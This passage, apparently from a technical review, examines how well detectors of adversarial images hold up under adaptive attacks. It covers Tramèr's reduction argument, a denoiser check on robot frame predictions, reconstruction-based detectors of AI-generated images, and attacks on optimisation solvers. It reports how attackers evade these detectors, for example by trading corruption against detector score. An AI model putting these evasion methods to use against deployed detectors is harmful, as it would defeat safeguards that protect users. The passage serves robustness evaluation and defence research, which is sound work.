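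The same check applies to *VoteAlign*, which missed at most about 0.5% of attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 0.012, with almost no false alarms. If these rates held against every attack within that budget, they would imply a classifier whose accuracy at a budget of 0.006 is only about half a percentage point below its clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right only 55% of the time at a budget of 0.004. Classifiers may have improved since then, but it would be unwise to assume that *VoteAlign*'s rates extend to all attacks.

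The reduction doesn't prove that detection is impossible or refute any particular detector. A detector with surprising results could be a breakthrough. The results would also be less surprising if unlimited computation made robust classification easy. Tramèr doubts this because the main limit seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The best published figures for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory well, at 37% for a detector with a budget of 8/255 and 39% for a classifier with half that budget.

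The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of altered pixels. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjoining altered pixels, which doesn't satisfy the inequality.

### A denoiser that checks a robot's predictions

The strongest recent evidence for the defenders' argument comes from *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026), which studied robots that predict a short sequence of future frames before acting. An attacker slightly alters the camera image to corrupt the prediction. The detector measures how much a denoiser would change the predicted frames, on the assumption that it would change corrupted ones more because they look unnatural.

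Chen and colleagues then let the attacker balance corruption against evading the detector. Corruption is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack. The average detector score for clean predictions was 0.369.

| Weight on evasion | AUROC | Detector score | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.562 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.156 |
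| 8 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.064 |

The attack keeps 56% of its original effect when the detector's AUROC is 0.31, which is already below chance. This weakens their conclusion that the defence holds because the attacker can't evade the detector without giving up the corruption. The fall from 0.279 to 0.064 shows that evasion reduces the corruption, but the attacker has no reason to go as far as 0.064.

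An AUROC far below 0.5 means attacked predictions look cleaner than clean ones, so a defender could also flag suspiciously low scores. That might catch the attacks in the last two rows. However, the attacker's score crosses the clean average somewhere between the second and third rows, where the attack keeps 56% to 86% of its effect.

It is less clear how much harm the remaining corruption would do. In another test by Chen and colleagues, the attacker didn't try to evade detection, yet a separate classifier misidentified the robot's task from the corrupted prediction in only 12% of cases. The trade-off experiment covered four simulated tasks and didn't require the attacker to fool an image classifier.

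### Reconstruction scores for AI-generated images

Two other studies from 2026 directly attack reconstruction scores used for a different task, telling AI-generated images from real photographs. A generative model usually reconstructs its own images more accurately than photographs, so these detectors treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image was generated.

In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered generated images to make them harder to reconstruct. At ℓ∞ budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC of three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below. Perturbations computed for one model's autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another's.

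To evade a perturbation detector that uses generator error, an attacker needs to lower the error rather than raise it, because a high score triggers the alarm. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions, on equal numbers of real and generated images. With a budget of 8/255 and full knowledge of the detector, the attacks reduced the accuracy of three detectors of generated images to nearly 0%. Accuracy can fall that low on a balanced test only if real images also pass as generated. One of the three detectors only compares the reconstruction error with a threshold, so the attack must have lowered that error for real photographs. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor its training data, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

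These attackers had an easier job, since they had to change only one score and had no classifier to fool. In the first study, a second score, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs the image's compressed code, became better at detecting the altered images as the perturbation grew. The attack on the first score had pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. But the attacker hadn't tried to control the second score, so this doesn't show that a pair of scores would withstand an attack on both.

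### Attacks on the solver

A split also depends on an optimisation algorithm. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* that small input changes can mislead such algorithms even when they contain no trained network. In their analysis of a linear least-squares fit, the furthest a perturbation can move the solution depends on the matrix being fitted.

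Without a penalty, the flat grey generator with one attack column is a fit of this kind. When the column is (1, −1, 1, −1, 0)/2, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the pair of estimates (brightness and attack weight) by at most 0.1. When the column is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)/2, which is easily confused with a change in brightness, the same length of perturbation can move the pair by up to 0.24. So overlap between the two models makes the split easier to manipulate, as well as slower to compute.

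One of their experiments used a robust PCA solver that separates photographs of a face into an expressionless image and a sparse part containing the expression. Barely visible changes to the input blurred the eyes and mouth in the output. This shows that an attacker can corrupt the split, but a detector might still flag the corrupted split, and the experiment did not include one.

Sofer and colleagues made a solver much less sensitive by training its settings on attacked inputs, with a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Training the settings on clean data alone made one solver more sensitive than the untrained version. They tested such training only on sparse recovery, not on robust PCA or a split with a generator.

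### The dictionary and GAN methods remain untested

There are no reported tests of the dictionary method or BSD-GAN against an attacker who knew the method. In both papers, Thaker and colleagues computed the test attacks using only the classifier. In the 2023 paper, "white-box" means that the attacker has access to the classifier's weights, but not to the generator or the attack dictionary. The 2022 paper tested three additional attacks that were not in the dictionary, but they weren't designed to evade it either.

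The papers' aims partly explain this omission. In 2022, Thaker and colleagues wrote that their approach was not primarily a defence, and a year later they again put identifying the attack type first. But both papers compare their methods' accuracy with that of adversarially trained networks. This comparison favours the split methods, because the attacks on them did not account for the splitting step, while an ordinary attack on an adversarially trained network targets the whole defence.

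Tramèr's check can't be applied to attack typing, which provides neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate that the check needs. The closest adaptive evidence for an explicit attack model comes from the harder test of the purifier TARO, where adding a learned model of perturbations raised accuracy by 16 points. That experiment involved no alarm, and its attack model was a trained network instead of a dictionary.

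A proper test of the dictionary or GAN method would give the attacker the generator, the dictionary and the threshold, and would try more than one kind of adaptive attack. Following Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, it would use harder images than MNIST and report the share of attacks detected at a 1% false alarm rate. It should also repeat the attacks on the detector with its attack component removed. Without that comparison, the test could not show whether the explicit split makes evasion harder than generator error alone does.
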